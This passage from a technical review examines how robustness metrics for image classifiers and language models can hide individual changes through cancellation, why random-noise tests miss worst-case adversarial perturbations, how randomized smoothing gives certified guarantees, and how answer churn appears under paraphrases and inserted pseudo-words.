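Cancellation between images of the same class is harder to justify. Ricker and colleagues describe a detector as robust and unbiased if a transformation leaves its scores almost unchanged, so that both mean shifts are close to zero. But the mean shifts can also be close to zero when individual scores change a lot, because large rises on some images can offset large falls on others.

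Three of the detectors they tested under JPEG compression show how the parts of the measure fit together:

| Detector | Mean shift, real images | Mean shift, fake images | ATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | −0.547 | −0.528 | 1.074 |
| RINE | +0.149 | −0.148 | 0.150 |
| UnivFD | +0.063 | −0.073 | 0.151 |

The mean shifts here are averages over all compression levels. For AIDE, both classes moved strongly towards "real", so their shifts barely cancel in the total. AIDE's average accuracy on these images rose under compression, so a tester looking only at accuracy would have missed the bias. For RINE, the two classes' average shifts almost cancel, yet ATS is 0.150. Their sum must therefore have been positive at some compression levels and negative at others. ATS would not have shown this if Ricker and colleagues had taken the absolute value after averaging over the levels.

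The signed shifts also show the direction of a bias. In a smaller experiment, Ricker and colleagues trained one detector on compressed real images and uncompressed fakes, and another on the reverse. Compression shifted the first detector towards "real" and the second towards "fake". A standard robustness test, which compresses both classes equally and measures accuracy, gave similar results for both detectors.

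The average can also run over the classes' scores. At EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran, in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, added Gaussian noise to images and recorded the change cₖ in each class's score before softmax. For K classes, their sensitivity is

S = Var[(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K)/K]

averaged over repeated training runs. The variance prevents changes on different draws from cancelling. But the formula averages over classes first, so a rise in one class's score can cancel a fall in another's.

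This can remove the changes that affect the label. Suppose noise in the two-class running example always moves the two scores by equal amounts in opposite directions. The average score never changes, so S is zero, but the margin has a standard deviation of 1 and 2.3% of draws flip the label. If noise instead adds the same random amount to both scores, S is positive but the margin stays fixed.

Forouzesh and colleagues nevertheless found a correlation of 0.97 between the logarithms of S and test loss across a range of convolutional networks. One likely reason is that the changes in class scores are uncorrelated in a network with independent random weights. The variance of their average is then the variance of a single score's change divided by K, so S rises and falls with the sensitivity of the individual scores. Training could weaken this link because it adjusts the network to raise one score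 relative to the others.

They also measured sensitivity on four standard architectures and found that its correlation with test loss was 0.65 before softmax and 0.38 after. The formula for S, as written, cannot have produced the second figure, because probabilities always sum to one and their average change is therefore exactly zero. They may instead have calculated a variance for each class and then averaged the variances, which would prevent changes in different classes from cancelling.

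### Squared changes and squared errors

The mean squared difference between clean and perturbed outputs, which Levene and Harris use, squares each change before averaging, so nothing cancels. Their main robustness measure is based on a different quantity, the squared error against the correct answer. If the clean output has an error e and noise changes the output by Δ, the squared error becomes

(e + Δ)² = e² + 2eΔ + Δ²

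The middle term is negative when the change moves the output towards the correct answer. It can then offset the last term, so the squared error can stay the same even though the output has changed. For example, if the correct value is 10 and noise moves a prediction from 11 to 9, the squared error is 1 both before and after, although the squared change is 4.

Levene and Harris use a high quantile instead of the mean to allow for unlucky noise. They perturb the whole test set, calculate the mean squared error, and repeat this with new noise. Their measure θ is the level that the error stays at or below in 95% of repetitions. Because each repetition averages over the test set, θ does not limit the error on individual inputs. In their test on 1,000 handwritten digits, one completely wrong prediction would add at most 0.001 to the mean squared error.

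For classifiers, the Brier score replaces the squared error. It compares the predicted probabilities with the correct class and runs from 0 to 1. It does not depend directly on the predicted label. With two classes, a fall in the correct class's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the score from 0.01 to 0.16 without changing the predicted label. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the predicted label but raises the score only from 0.24 to 0.26.

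Levene and Harris compare data sets by dividing θ by the error on clean inputs. This ratio penalises accurate models. With noise on every numerical feature, the digit classifier's θ reached twice its clean error at a noise level of about 0.15, while the heart-disease classifier's θ stayed below twice its clean error even at a noise level of 1, the highest they tested. The digit classifier's clean error was only 0.014, so doubling it added just 0.014. The heart-disease classifier's clean error was 0.106, and its error had risen by about 0.10 at the highest noise level.

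### The measures compared

In the table, x is an input, x′ is its perturbed version, f is a score and y is a label coded as 0 or 1. Averages are over inputs unless marked otherwise in the formula.

| Measure | Formula | Can opposite changes cancel? | Does it consider the label? | What a value near zero implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean elementary effect | average of (change in output)/(step) over starting points | Yes | No | The input has little effect, or its effects have mixed signs |
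| μ* | average of the absolute elementary effects | No | No | The input has little effect on average |
| ScoreSens | average of f(x′) − f(x) for one name | Yes, between comments | No | The name causes no consistent shift |
| ScoreDev | average of the standard deviation of f(x′) across names | No | No | Different names give similar scores, though all may differ from the original |
| ScoreRange | average of highest f(x′) − lowest f(x′) across names | No | No | As for ScoreDev |
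| LabelDist | 1 − (toxic before and after)/(toxic before or after), averaged over names | No | Yes | Few labels change relative to the number of toxic ones |
| Classification sensitivity | average of y(x′) − y(x) | Yes | Yes | Flips are rare, or equally common in both directions |
| Classification sensitivity by starting label | the same average, for inputs with one starting label | No | Yes | Few inputs with that label flip |
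| Right-to-wrong flips | share of pairs with x right and x′ wrong | No | Only whether the answer is right | Few right answers are lost, perhaps because few were right |
| R_class | expected probability that the decision stays the same | No | Yes | Nearly every perturbation changes the decision |
| Mean score shift | average of f(x′) − f(x) within one true class | Yes, between images | Only the true class | The transformation causes no consistent shift in that class |
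| ATS | average over levels of the absolute sum of the real and fake mean shifts | Yes, between images and classes, but not between levels | Only the true class | Neither class is favoured, but accuracy may have collapsed |
| S | variance of the average change across class scores | Yes, between classes, but not between draws | No | The average score changes little or by a constant amount, but the margin may vary |
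| Mean squared change | average of (f(x′) − f(x))² | No | No | Outputs barely change on average |
| θ | 95% quantile, over noise draws, of the mean squared error | A change can offset an existing error | Only the correct answer | Perturbed outputs are close to the correct answers on average, in at least 95% of draws |

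## What does stability under random noise say about the worst perturbation?

A measure that stops opposite changes from cancelling can still be an average over random perturbations. Such an average is hardly affected by a perturbation that random draws almost never produce, however much damage that perturbation does. The worst-case, or adversarial, perturbation of an image is usually this rare. In the linear running example, a perturbation of length 0.1 can change the label (length here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). Typical noise is fifty times as long, with a length of 5, but it changes the label in only 2.3% of draws.

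### Why a zero expected effect does not explain this

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that adding random noise to training images would be a very inefficient way to make a network resist adversarial perturbations. Noise with "zero mean and zero covariance" has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector, so in many cases it will have "essentially no effect". Zero covariance must mean here that the noise in different pixels is uncorrelated, since noise has nonzero variance.

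Their conclusion holds for typical image classifiers, but the zero expectation does not prove it. In a linear classifier, the output change Δ is the dot product of the noise with the weight vector, so an expected dot product of zero means only that the mean change is zero, which is true for any weights. Suppose the input is a single pixel and the noise is +0.05 or −0.05 with equal probability. The expected change is zero, but every draw changes the margin as much as any perturbation of that size can, and half of all draws are the worst case.

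The argument works if we compare the standard deviation of the change with the worst change. Suppose each pixel changes by +0.05 or −0.05 at random. The standard deviation is 0.05 times the length of the weight vector, while the worst change is 0.05 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With weights of ±0.2, as in the running example, the two grow at different rates:

| Pixels | Mean change | Standard deviation | Worst change | Worst change ÷ standard deviation |
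|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The worst change in the margin grows in proportion to the number of pixels, but the standard deviation of the change under random signs grows only with the square root of that number, because the signs mostly cancel within each draw. With 10,000 pixels, the chance that random signs lower the margin by at least a tenth of the worst amount is below one in 10²¹, by Hoeffding's inequality.

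Goodfellow and colleagues derived the linear growth of the worst case themselves earlier in the paper. They also pointed out that digital images often store brightness in 256 steps, so a classifier has no good reason to react to changes smaller than one step. In the running example, a change of 0.001 in each pixel, about a quarter of a step, is enough to bring the margin to zero.

Their experiments on handwritten digits are consistent with this. A linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% under the worst perturbation that changed each pixel by at most a quarter of the brightness range. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images. Training it with random noise of the same maximum size left that error rate at 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another, while training on adversarial images reduced it to 17.9%.

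Deep networks are not linear, however, and random tests are less informative for them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found significantly more non-linearity along an adversarial direction than along a random one. A network's response can therefore be nearly linear under random noise but clearly non-linear under an adversarial perturbation.

### How much longer random noise has to be

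For a two-class linear classifier, the nearest label change is m/‖w‖ away, which is 2/20 = 0.1 in the running example. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is parallel to the weight vector w. When d is large, a random direction in d dimensions is nearly perpendicular to w.

*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why. The alignment between a random direction and a fixed one in d dimensions is their dot product when both have length 1. Its mean is zero because every direction is as likely as its opposite. Its variance is 1/d because the squared coordinates of the random direction sum to 1 and each has the same average. The alignment is therefore typically about 1/√d in size, or 1/100 for 10,000 pixels.

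In a typical random direction, the boundary is then about √d times as far away as in the worst direction, so the distance here is 100 × 0.1 = 10. Gaussian noise has a typical length of σ√d = 5, half that distance. This again shows that the boundary is two standard deviations away and that 2.3% of draws cross it.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the √d ratio holds with high probability for linear classifiers, up to constant factors that do not depend on d. They also showed that the worst perturbation within a subspace spanned by k random directions is about √(d/k) times as long as the shortest distance. If the running example allowed only 100 random directions out of 10,000, the worst perturbation would have a length of about 1. That is ten times the minimum but only a fifth of the length of typical noise, so even a very restricted search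 finds harmful perturbations much more effectively than random sampling.

Their proof covers a curved boundary only if it is almost flat. At every boundary point, a large ball must fit on each side, touching the boundary without crossing it. With 10,000 pixels and one random direction, the balls' radius must be more than 50,000 times the distance from the image to the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues nevertheless report that their estimates were very accurate for the leading image networks of the time. The condition is probably stricter than necessary, because random directions mostly avoid the few in which the boundary curves strongly.

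Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the result to other kinds of noise. They studied how far the noise must be scaled up before a chosen share of draws changes the label. For the running example and a share of 2.3%, their bounds give a noise length between 3.6 and 11.6, and the true value is 5. For noise with a fixed limit on each pixel, the ratio depends on the sum of the absolute weights divided by the length of the weight vector, the same quantity as in the table above. They prove that it is of order √d if the weights point in a random direction. If the classifier uses only one pixel, there is no gap. For non-linear classifiers, the results require the boundary near the input to lie between two parallel planes that are close together.

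### Why a flip probability does not reveal the distance

In a linear two-class classifier, the flip probability under Gaussian noise is Φ(−r/σ), where r is the distance to the nearest label change. A tester who knows that the classifier is linear can therefore calculate r from the flip probability. A flip probability of 2.3% means that r is 2σ, which is 0.1 when σ is 0.05. The mean change can't be used to find r because it is zero at any distance.

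The three versions of the running example show that the formula fails when the margin curves. A fourth version is the linear classifier with the label switched inside a ball of radius 0.0005, whose nearest point is 0.001 from the clean input.

| Classifier | Mean change | Flip probability | Nearest label change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 2.3% | 0.1 |
| Slope, with curvature −0.12 in every pixel | −1.5 | 30.9% | 0.1 |
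| No slope, curvatures +400 and −400 | 0 | 3.1% | 0.1 |
| Linear, with a tiny region of the other label | about 0 | 2.3% | 0.001 |

The first three classifiers have the same worst case, to within rounding, although the second flips about 13 times as often as the first and 10 times as often as the third. The worst cases of the first and last classifiers differ by a factor of 100, but their means, variances and flip probabilities under random noise are the same to any precision a tester could achieve, because no realistic number of draws would land in the tiny region.

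### Average sensitivity and the worst direction

Zhang and colleagues base their robustness measure on the worst direction. They measure the output change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the class probabilities stay the same and positive otherwise. Changes therefore can't cancel. For a small perturbation δ, the divergence is approximately

½δᵀFδ

The Fisher information matrix F describes how steeply the logarithm of each class's probability changes with the input, with greater weight on more likely classes. Among all perturbations of length r, the largest divergence is ½r²λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of F. The average over random directions is ½r² tr F/d, where the trace, tr F, is the sum of all the eigenvalues. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) also describes the trace as a measure of total sensitivity rather than of sensitivity in the single worst direction.

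In the linear running example, F has only one non-zero eigenvalue, about 42, so its trace is also about 42. The effect in the worst direction is therefore d = 10,000 times the average effect. The factor is d rather than √d because the divergence grows with the square of the margin change.

Under Gaussian noise, the average divergence is approximately ½σ² tr F. With two classes and a linear margin, this equals ½p(1 − p)s², where p is the probability of the winning class and s² is the variance of the margin change, so the average divergence depends on that variance and not on the mean change. At one step, Zhang and colleagues write λ where the trace should be, and the trace can exceed λ by a factor of almost the number of classes.

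Their experiments show that random directions can greatly underestimate the worst one. Using the network's gradients, they estimated an average λ of 5.95 on medical images and 0.73 on the 100-class photographs of CIFAR-100. When they took the largest value found among random directions in the input, the estimates were 0.0056 and 0.0032, about 1,000 and 230 times lower. They stress that both methods ranked the two datasets in the same order, but with only two datasets, the rankings would match half the time by chance.

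Even λ describes only very small perturbations. Among four networks trained on CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 had the highest λ and VGG16 the lowest, and a standard attack succeeded most often on DenseNet121 (55% of images) and least often on VGG16 (14%). But the attack succeeded less often on ResNet18 (23%) than on a vision transformer (39%), even though ResNet18 had the higher λ.

### How often random tests find a known weakness

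Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculated how likely a random test is to reveal a nearby label change. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at a distance r from the input, and the tester draws perturbations uniformly from a ball of radius R around the input, with R at least r. The chance that a draw changes the label is at most

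½(1 − r²/R²)^(d/2)

If R and r stay fixed, this limit falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. For such an image, the limit is about 3 in 10²⁸ when the random perturbations are up to five times as long as the shortest harmful one, and about one in ten million when they are up to ten times as long.

The exponential fall depends on holding the total length of the noise fixed. If the noise level in each pixel is fixed instead, the total length grows with √d, which offsets the effect of the extra dimensions. With r = 0.1, noise of length 5 and 10,000 pixels, the limit is 6.8%, compared with a true flip probability of 2.3%. With a million pixels, the same noise level of 0.05 per pixel would give noise of length 50 and the limit would still be 6.8%, but if the length stayed at 5, the limit would be below one in 10⁸⁷. Sutton and colleagues warn about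 this difference, which matters in practice because testers usually set the noise per pixel.

To test the idea on trained networks, they looked for a small adversarial perturbation of each image. If they found one, they tried 2,000 random perturbations of up to two, five or ten times its length. For the three smaller datasets, they trained a separate network for each pair of classes. The table gives medians over several of these pairs, measured on test images. For ImageNet, they used two existing 1,000-class networks and tested them on 20,480 images.

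| Dataset | Correctly classified images with a small adversarial perturbation | Of these, label changed by at least one random perturbation up to 5 times as long | Up to 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.0% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | almost none | 1.4% |

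The CIFAR-10 perturbations were small, with average lengths between 0.35 and 1.47 depending on the pair of classes. Changing every value in the image by 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives a length of 1.1.

The last two columns count an image if even one of the 2,000 draws changed its label, so the probability that a single draw changes a label is much lower than those percentages. In one example, an adversarial perturbation of length 1.94 changed the label of a cat image. Of the 2,000 random perturbations ten times as long, 83 (about 4%) changed it. For an aeroplane image, only four changed the label.

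Random tests missed most of the weaknesses, which supports the general claim, but the results do not support the size of the theoretical limit. If the boundaries were flat and the measured distances correct, 2,000 draws at ten times the distance would change the label of at most about one CIFAR-10 image in 5,000, but they changed 41%. One likely reason is that Sutton and colleagues searched in a single direction for each image, so a shorter harmful perturbation may exist in another. If the true distance were half the measured one, about 0.3% of draws would cross a flat boundary, and 2,000 draws would almost always include one that changes the label. Curved boundaries could also contribute.

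Training with random noise did not remove the weaknesses. With the strongest per-value noise, which could change each value by as much as its whole range, average test accuracy over nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes fell from 93% to 84%, while the share of correctly classified images for which a small adversarial perturbation existed stayed at 90%.

### When random noise does find the weakness

Sutton and colleagues also constructed a case in which random perturbations often change labels, whatever the number of dimensions d. Two classes each fill half of a ball, and the decision boundary is the flat surface between them. Images can lie arbitrarily close to this boundary, and their typical distance from it shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

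If the perturbation comes from a ball of the same radius, exactly a quarter of draws change the label. To do so, a draw must point towards the boundary, which happens half the time, and go far enough to cross it. The distance it moves the image towards the boundary has the same distribution as the image's distance from the boundary, so it is the larger of the two half the time. The worst perturbation is still about √d times shorter than the noise, but the images lie so close to the boundary that noise of a fixed length often crosses it. The weakness is hidden under random noise only if typical images keep some distance from the boundary as the number of dimensions grows.

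The gap in length can also close if the noise is concentrated in a few directions that matter to the model. Franceschi and colleagues' result for Gaussian noise covers this case, since it allows the noise to be stronger in some directions than in others. Suppose the noise in the running example keeps its typical length of about 5 but is spread over fewer directions, one of which is that of the weight vector:

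| Directions with noise | Mean change | Standard deviation of the change | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 1 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 42% |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 49% |

The choice of directions matters because if the 100 directions were random, most of the noise would be orthogonal to the weight vector, and the standard deviation would typically still be about 1.

Random text edits may be closer to the lower rows than pixel noise is. A typo changes one or two tokens, and the Korean typing errors that Lee and Lee studied moved a model's internal features in a common direction. If such a direction strongly affects the model's answer, ordinary typos could do much of the damage a deliberate edit could. But Lee and Lee found the common shift whether or not the model then answered correctly, so it is unclear how often the shift strongly affects the answer. The √d results do not settle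 the question because they assume noise spread over many directions and an input that can change continuously.

### When an average does give a worst-case guarantee

Randomized smoothing turns stability under random noise into a guarantee about the worst case. The base classifier, which can be any classifier, votes by labelling noisy copies of an input, and the smoothed classifier returns the winning label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the winning label gets a share p of these votes, no perturbation shorter than

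σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed classifier's label. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. This is the two-class version. With more classes, the radius is half of σ times the difference between the values of Φ⁻¹ for the winner and the runner-up.

The proof is based on the worst case, which is the base classifier that loses votes fastest as the input moves. Suppose that 97.7% of noisy copies get the label "cat" at σ = 0.05, so Φ⁻¹(p) = 2. Among all base classifiers with this vote share, the worst case is a linear one whose boundary is at right angles to the movement. After the input has moved a distance t towards the boundary, its vote share for "cat" is Φ(2 − t/0.05), which stays above one half until t reaches 0.1. Any other base classifier with the same initial vote share keeps at least as many votes, so its smoothed version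 also predicts "cat" for any movement shorter than 0.1.

The guarantee is exact for the linear running example, because smoothing does not change a linear classifier's labels and 0.1 is the true distance to the boundary.

The method averages votes for a label rather than signed changes in the margin. If the weights in the running example were ten times larger and the clean margin stayed at 2, the mean change would still be zero, but the vote share would fall from 97.7% to 57.9%. The guaranteed radius would fall from 0.1 to 0.01, which is again the true distance. Each draw also counts as one vote, so a few extreme draws cannot outweigh the rest. In the earlier example where 99% of draws lower a margin of 2 by 2.1 and 1% raise it by 207.9, the mean change is zero, but 99% of the votes go to the other class.

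The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. In the fourth version of the running example, the base classifier gives the wrong label to a tiny region 0.001 from the clean input. The noise almost never lands there, so the region does not affect the votes or the guaranteed radius of 0.1. An image moved into that region would fool the base classifier but not the smoothed one. A tester who measures a 97.7% vote share and then deploys the base classifier alone has no worst-case guarantee.

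The guaranteed radius is also much smaller than the noise. Even a vote share of 99.9% gives a radius of only 3.1σ, or 0.155 in the running example, whereas the noise typically has length 5. The smoothed classifier is therefore useful only if the base classifier still recognises images under noise far larger than the perturbations the smoothed classifier has to withstand. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images for this reason. Sutton and colleagues found that noise alone did little to make their networks robust, but they added it only during training and did not take a vote afterwards.

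Nobody can calculate the vote share of a deep network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from random draws and used a lower confidence limit. If all 100 draws give the same label, the guaranteed radius at 99.9% confidence is 1.5σ. If all 100,000 agree, it is only 3.8σ. In their experiments, 100,000 draws took 110 seconds for each ImageNet image on a graphics card of the time. A prediction without a guaranteed radius needs fewer draws, but the classifier abstains if the vote is too close. It abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 draws and on 1% with 10,000 draws.

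Sutton and colleagues object that methods based on random noise need exponentially many draws to find even one perturbation that changes the label. This is a serious problem for anyone using noise to search for weaknesses in an existing classifier. It does not undermine Cohen and colleagues' guarantee, which relies on the share of votes and does not require the draws to include a harmful perturbation.

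Guaranteeing stability over a larger radius requires stronger noise, which lowers accuracy. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues' best ImageNet classifier for a radius of 0.5 was correct on 67% of clean images and provably correct within that radius on 49%. Their best classifier for a radius of 3 was correct on 44% and provably correct on 12%.

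## Can accuracy hold steady while many individual answers change?

Tests of language models often report only the accuracy on clean questions and the accuracy on perturbed ones. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, the difference between these accuracies is the mean change in score, so flips from right to wrong cancel flips from wrong to right.

### Counting flips in a two-by-two table

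Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, asked GPT-4o 144 competition maths questions from the MATH-500 test set. They then asked several paraphrases of each question and took the majority result. The rates they report correspond to these counts:

| | Right after paraphrasing | Wrong after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| **Right on the original wording** | 107 | 7 |
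| **Wrong on the original wording** | 7 | 23 |

GPT-4o got 114 questions right both before and after, an accuracy of 79.2%, but not the same 114. The table gives two measures, each a share of all questions:

net accuracy change = wrong-to-right − right-to-wrong

churn = wrong-to-right + right-to-wrong

Here the net accuracy change is zero and the churn is 14/144, or 9.7%.

The two accuracies set limits on churn. It must be at least the size of the net change, and at most the share of questions wrong before plus the share wrong after, because every flipped question is wrong at one of those times. If accuracy is 50% before and after, churn can be anything from 0 to 100%. At 95% it can be at most 10%, and at 99% at most 2%. Unchanged accuracy is therefore much better evidence of stable answers when nearly all of them are right. Very low accuracy also limits churn, since every flipped question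 is right at one of the two times.

Neither measure detects when one wrong answer replaces another, and both count a refusal to answer as a wrong answer. Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model, had exactly the same accuracy before and after paraphrasing on 385 questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed to elicit common misconceptions. Faghih and colleagues graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the grade changed for 23.1% of the questions. Their reported rates imply that 22 right answers were lost and 22 gained, a churn of 11.4%. The remaining grade changes, about half of the total, were between a wrong answer and no answer. These changes matter because a user may act on a wrong answer but not on "I don't know".

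### Paraphrased questions

The full study covered 13 models and four sets of questions, two factual and two mathematical. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues discarded any that shared too many words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks on meaning.

Accuracy usually moved by 0 to 5 points, and by 7.3 at most. Individual answers changed much more. The highest churn was 23.3%, for Qwen3 0.6B on MATH-500, where accuracy fell by 4.7 points.

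These figures compare the original answer with a majority vote, which hides occasional failures. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4.1's majority answer differed from its original answer in correctness on only 3.1% of questions, but 15.1% of questions had at least one wording that gave a different result. The second figure tends to rise with the number of paraphrases tried, so it is not comparable between studies.

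The changes did not cancel completely, either. On GSM8K, all 13 models were 3.3 to 6.4 points less accurate on average over all wordings than on the original wording. Some of this loss may come from faulty paraphrases. Human annotators agreed with the automatic checks on 92.4% of a sample of GSM8K pairs, and on about 97.7% when GPT-5 also had to approve each paraphrase. With this extra check, churn fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama 3 8B. Faulty paraphrases may therefore explain a third to a half of the churn in the two stronger models, but little of it in the weaker Llama 3 8B.

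Answers can also change by chance. A language model normally draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Faghih and colleagues prevented this with deterministic decoding, in which the model always takes the highest-scoring token, so differences between answers should come from the wording. However, they did not repeat identical prompts to confirm this, and deterministic decoding does not rule out technical causes such as the padding differences that Kasa and colleagues studied.

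### Meaningless words before the question

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) measured this run-to-run variation directly. They placed about 10,000 tokens of random pseudo-words, such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa", before each question. These carry no information about the answer, so any effect comes from their presence alone.

Eight models answered 500 questions from each of MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), plus 190 graduate-level science questions from GPQA. Each model answered every question 20 times without pseudo-words and 20 times with them (twice for each of ten random texts). Reasoning before the answer was off or at its lowest setting.

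For each question, they subtracted the share of correct answers without pseudo-words from the share with pseudo-words. The net accuracy change is the average of these differences over all questions. They call the average of the absolute differences "instability". They also report the average drop in accuracy among the worst-affected tenth of questions.

Chance alone would make instability positive. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 20 runs will differ by about 13 percentage points on average even if nothing has changed. To estimate this effect, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly drew mock "before" and "after" samples from the runs without pseudo-words, calculated the same measures, and subtracted the averages from the observed values. The results for MMLU-Pro, in percentage points apart from the accuracies, were:

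| Model | Accuracy without pseudo-words | Net accuracy change | Instability | Average fall in the worst-affected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
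| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4% | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

Grok 4.20's accuracy hardly changed, but its chance of answering correctly fell by an average of about 21 percentage points on the 50 worst-affected questions. Accuracy changed by at most one point in 21 of the 32 combinations of model and dataset, which covered four datasets. In the other 11, the changes ranged from −5.9 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SimpleQA to +8.5 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on GPQA.

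In one MMLU-Pro question, the model had to find the vowel without a vertical axis of symmetry. GPT-5.4 picked Z, which is not a vowel, on the clean prompt but correctly picked E after the pseudo-words. In another question, it computed 22/2 + 9 correctly on the clean prompt but answered 19 after the pseudo-words.

The correction for chance probably removes too much, because it subtracts the full chance level. When a question's true change is large, random variation raises some estimates and lowers others, so it adds little to the average size of the change. Zhang and colleagues also used half of the runs to find the worst-affected tenth of questions and the other half to measure its fall. This avoids picking questions that merely had bad luck, and it gave a larger fall than the table's method in 31 of the 32 combinations.

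Instability can still miss changes that cancel out across the ten random texts. A question that is easier after five of them and harder after the other five counts as stable. This happens because instability averages the size of each question's mean change μ and leaves out the variance around it.

### Which questions change

The effect on a given question was fairly repeatable within a model but unrelated between models. Zhang and colleagues split each model's MMLU-Pro runs in half, and the per-question changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73. Between different models, the average correlation was 0.00. Two models' lists of their 50 worst-affected questions had about eight in common, compared with five expected by chance.

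A tester therefore can't compile a list of fragile questions with one model and use it for another. Answers to ambiguous questions were no more likely to change than answers to clear ones. Answers did change more when the model was already unsure, with a modest correlation of 0.21, but this uncertainty did not predict whether the pseudo-words would help or hurt.

Even ten tokens of pseudo-words caused noticeable instability. Longer texts generally caused more, although for GPT-5.5 the fall in the worst-affected tenth stopped growing after 100 tokens. Length also affected which answers changed. For GPT-5.4, the correlation between the effects of 10 and 100 tokens was 0.59, but between 10 and 10,000 it was only 0.08. A test with short additions is therefore a poor predictor of which answers will fail in a long conversation.

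Random tokens, unrelated web pages and earlier question-and-answer turns also caused instability, and the question-and-answer turns caused the most. The effects of these three kinds of text and of the pseudo-words on individual questions were moderately correlated, at 0.37 on average for MMLU-Pro.

Using more computation when answering made answers steadier. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to think step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and the drop in the worst-affected tenth shrank from 19.7 to 6.4. The net accuracy change was 0.0 with and without step-by-step thinking, so a tester who tracked only accuracy under perturbation would have missed the improvement. For GPT-5.4, even a low level of reasoning sharply reduced both measures, but raising the level from medium to high did not reduce the worst drops further.

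Faghih and colleagues also found that answers were steadier with larger models and longer reasoning. Part of that gain may come from higher accuracy alone, because more accurate models have less room for churn. On MATH-500, reasoning halved Qwen3 0.6B's churn from 23.3% to 11.5% but also raised its accuracy from 58.9% to 90.3%. GPT-4.1's accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose only from 78.0% to 81.2%, too little to explain the two-thirds fall in its instability.

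Further training can make the worst falls in accuracy larger while bringing the net change closer to zero. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, the base version of Gemma 4 12B had a net accuracy change of −0.5 points and an average fall of 24.5 points in the worst-affected tenth. The version trained to follow instructions had a net change of −0.1 points and an average fall of 40.7 points in its worst-affected tenth.

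### One word after the question

Random edits can lower accuracy. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) appended a single word to 900 questions from GSM8K, MMLU and ARC-Easy (elementary science). Random words such as "banana" or "quantum" lowered average accuracy in all seven models they tested, and the drop was statistically significant in all but Llama 3.2 1B.

They do not report how many individual answers flipped, but a minimum can be calculated from their effect sizes. Each effect size is the mean change μ divided by s, the standard deviation of the change across questions, so the variance s² can be calculated from the effect size and the mean. The mean squared change is μ² + s². Since a question's score can change by at most 1, the square of a change is never larger than its absolute value, and the mean absolute change must be at least μ² + s². With one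 perturbed version per question, the mean absolute change equals churn.

| Model | Accuracy on clean questions | With a random word | Net accuracy change (points) | Mean absolute change, at least (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 64.7% | 60.3% | −4.4 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 45.9% | −13.2 | 15.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.4% | 15.7% | −8.7 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.0% | 19.5% | −6.5 | 11.1 |
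| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.1% | 10.0% | −1.1 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.7% | 25.1% | −3.6 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.9% | 30.4% | −3.4 | 9.7 |

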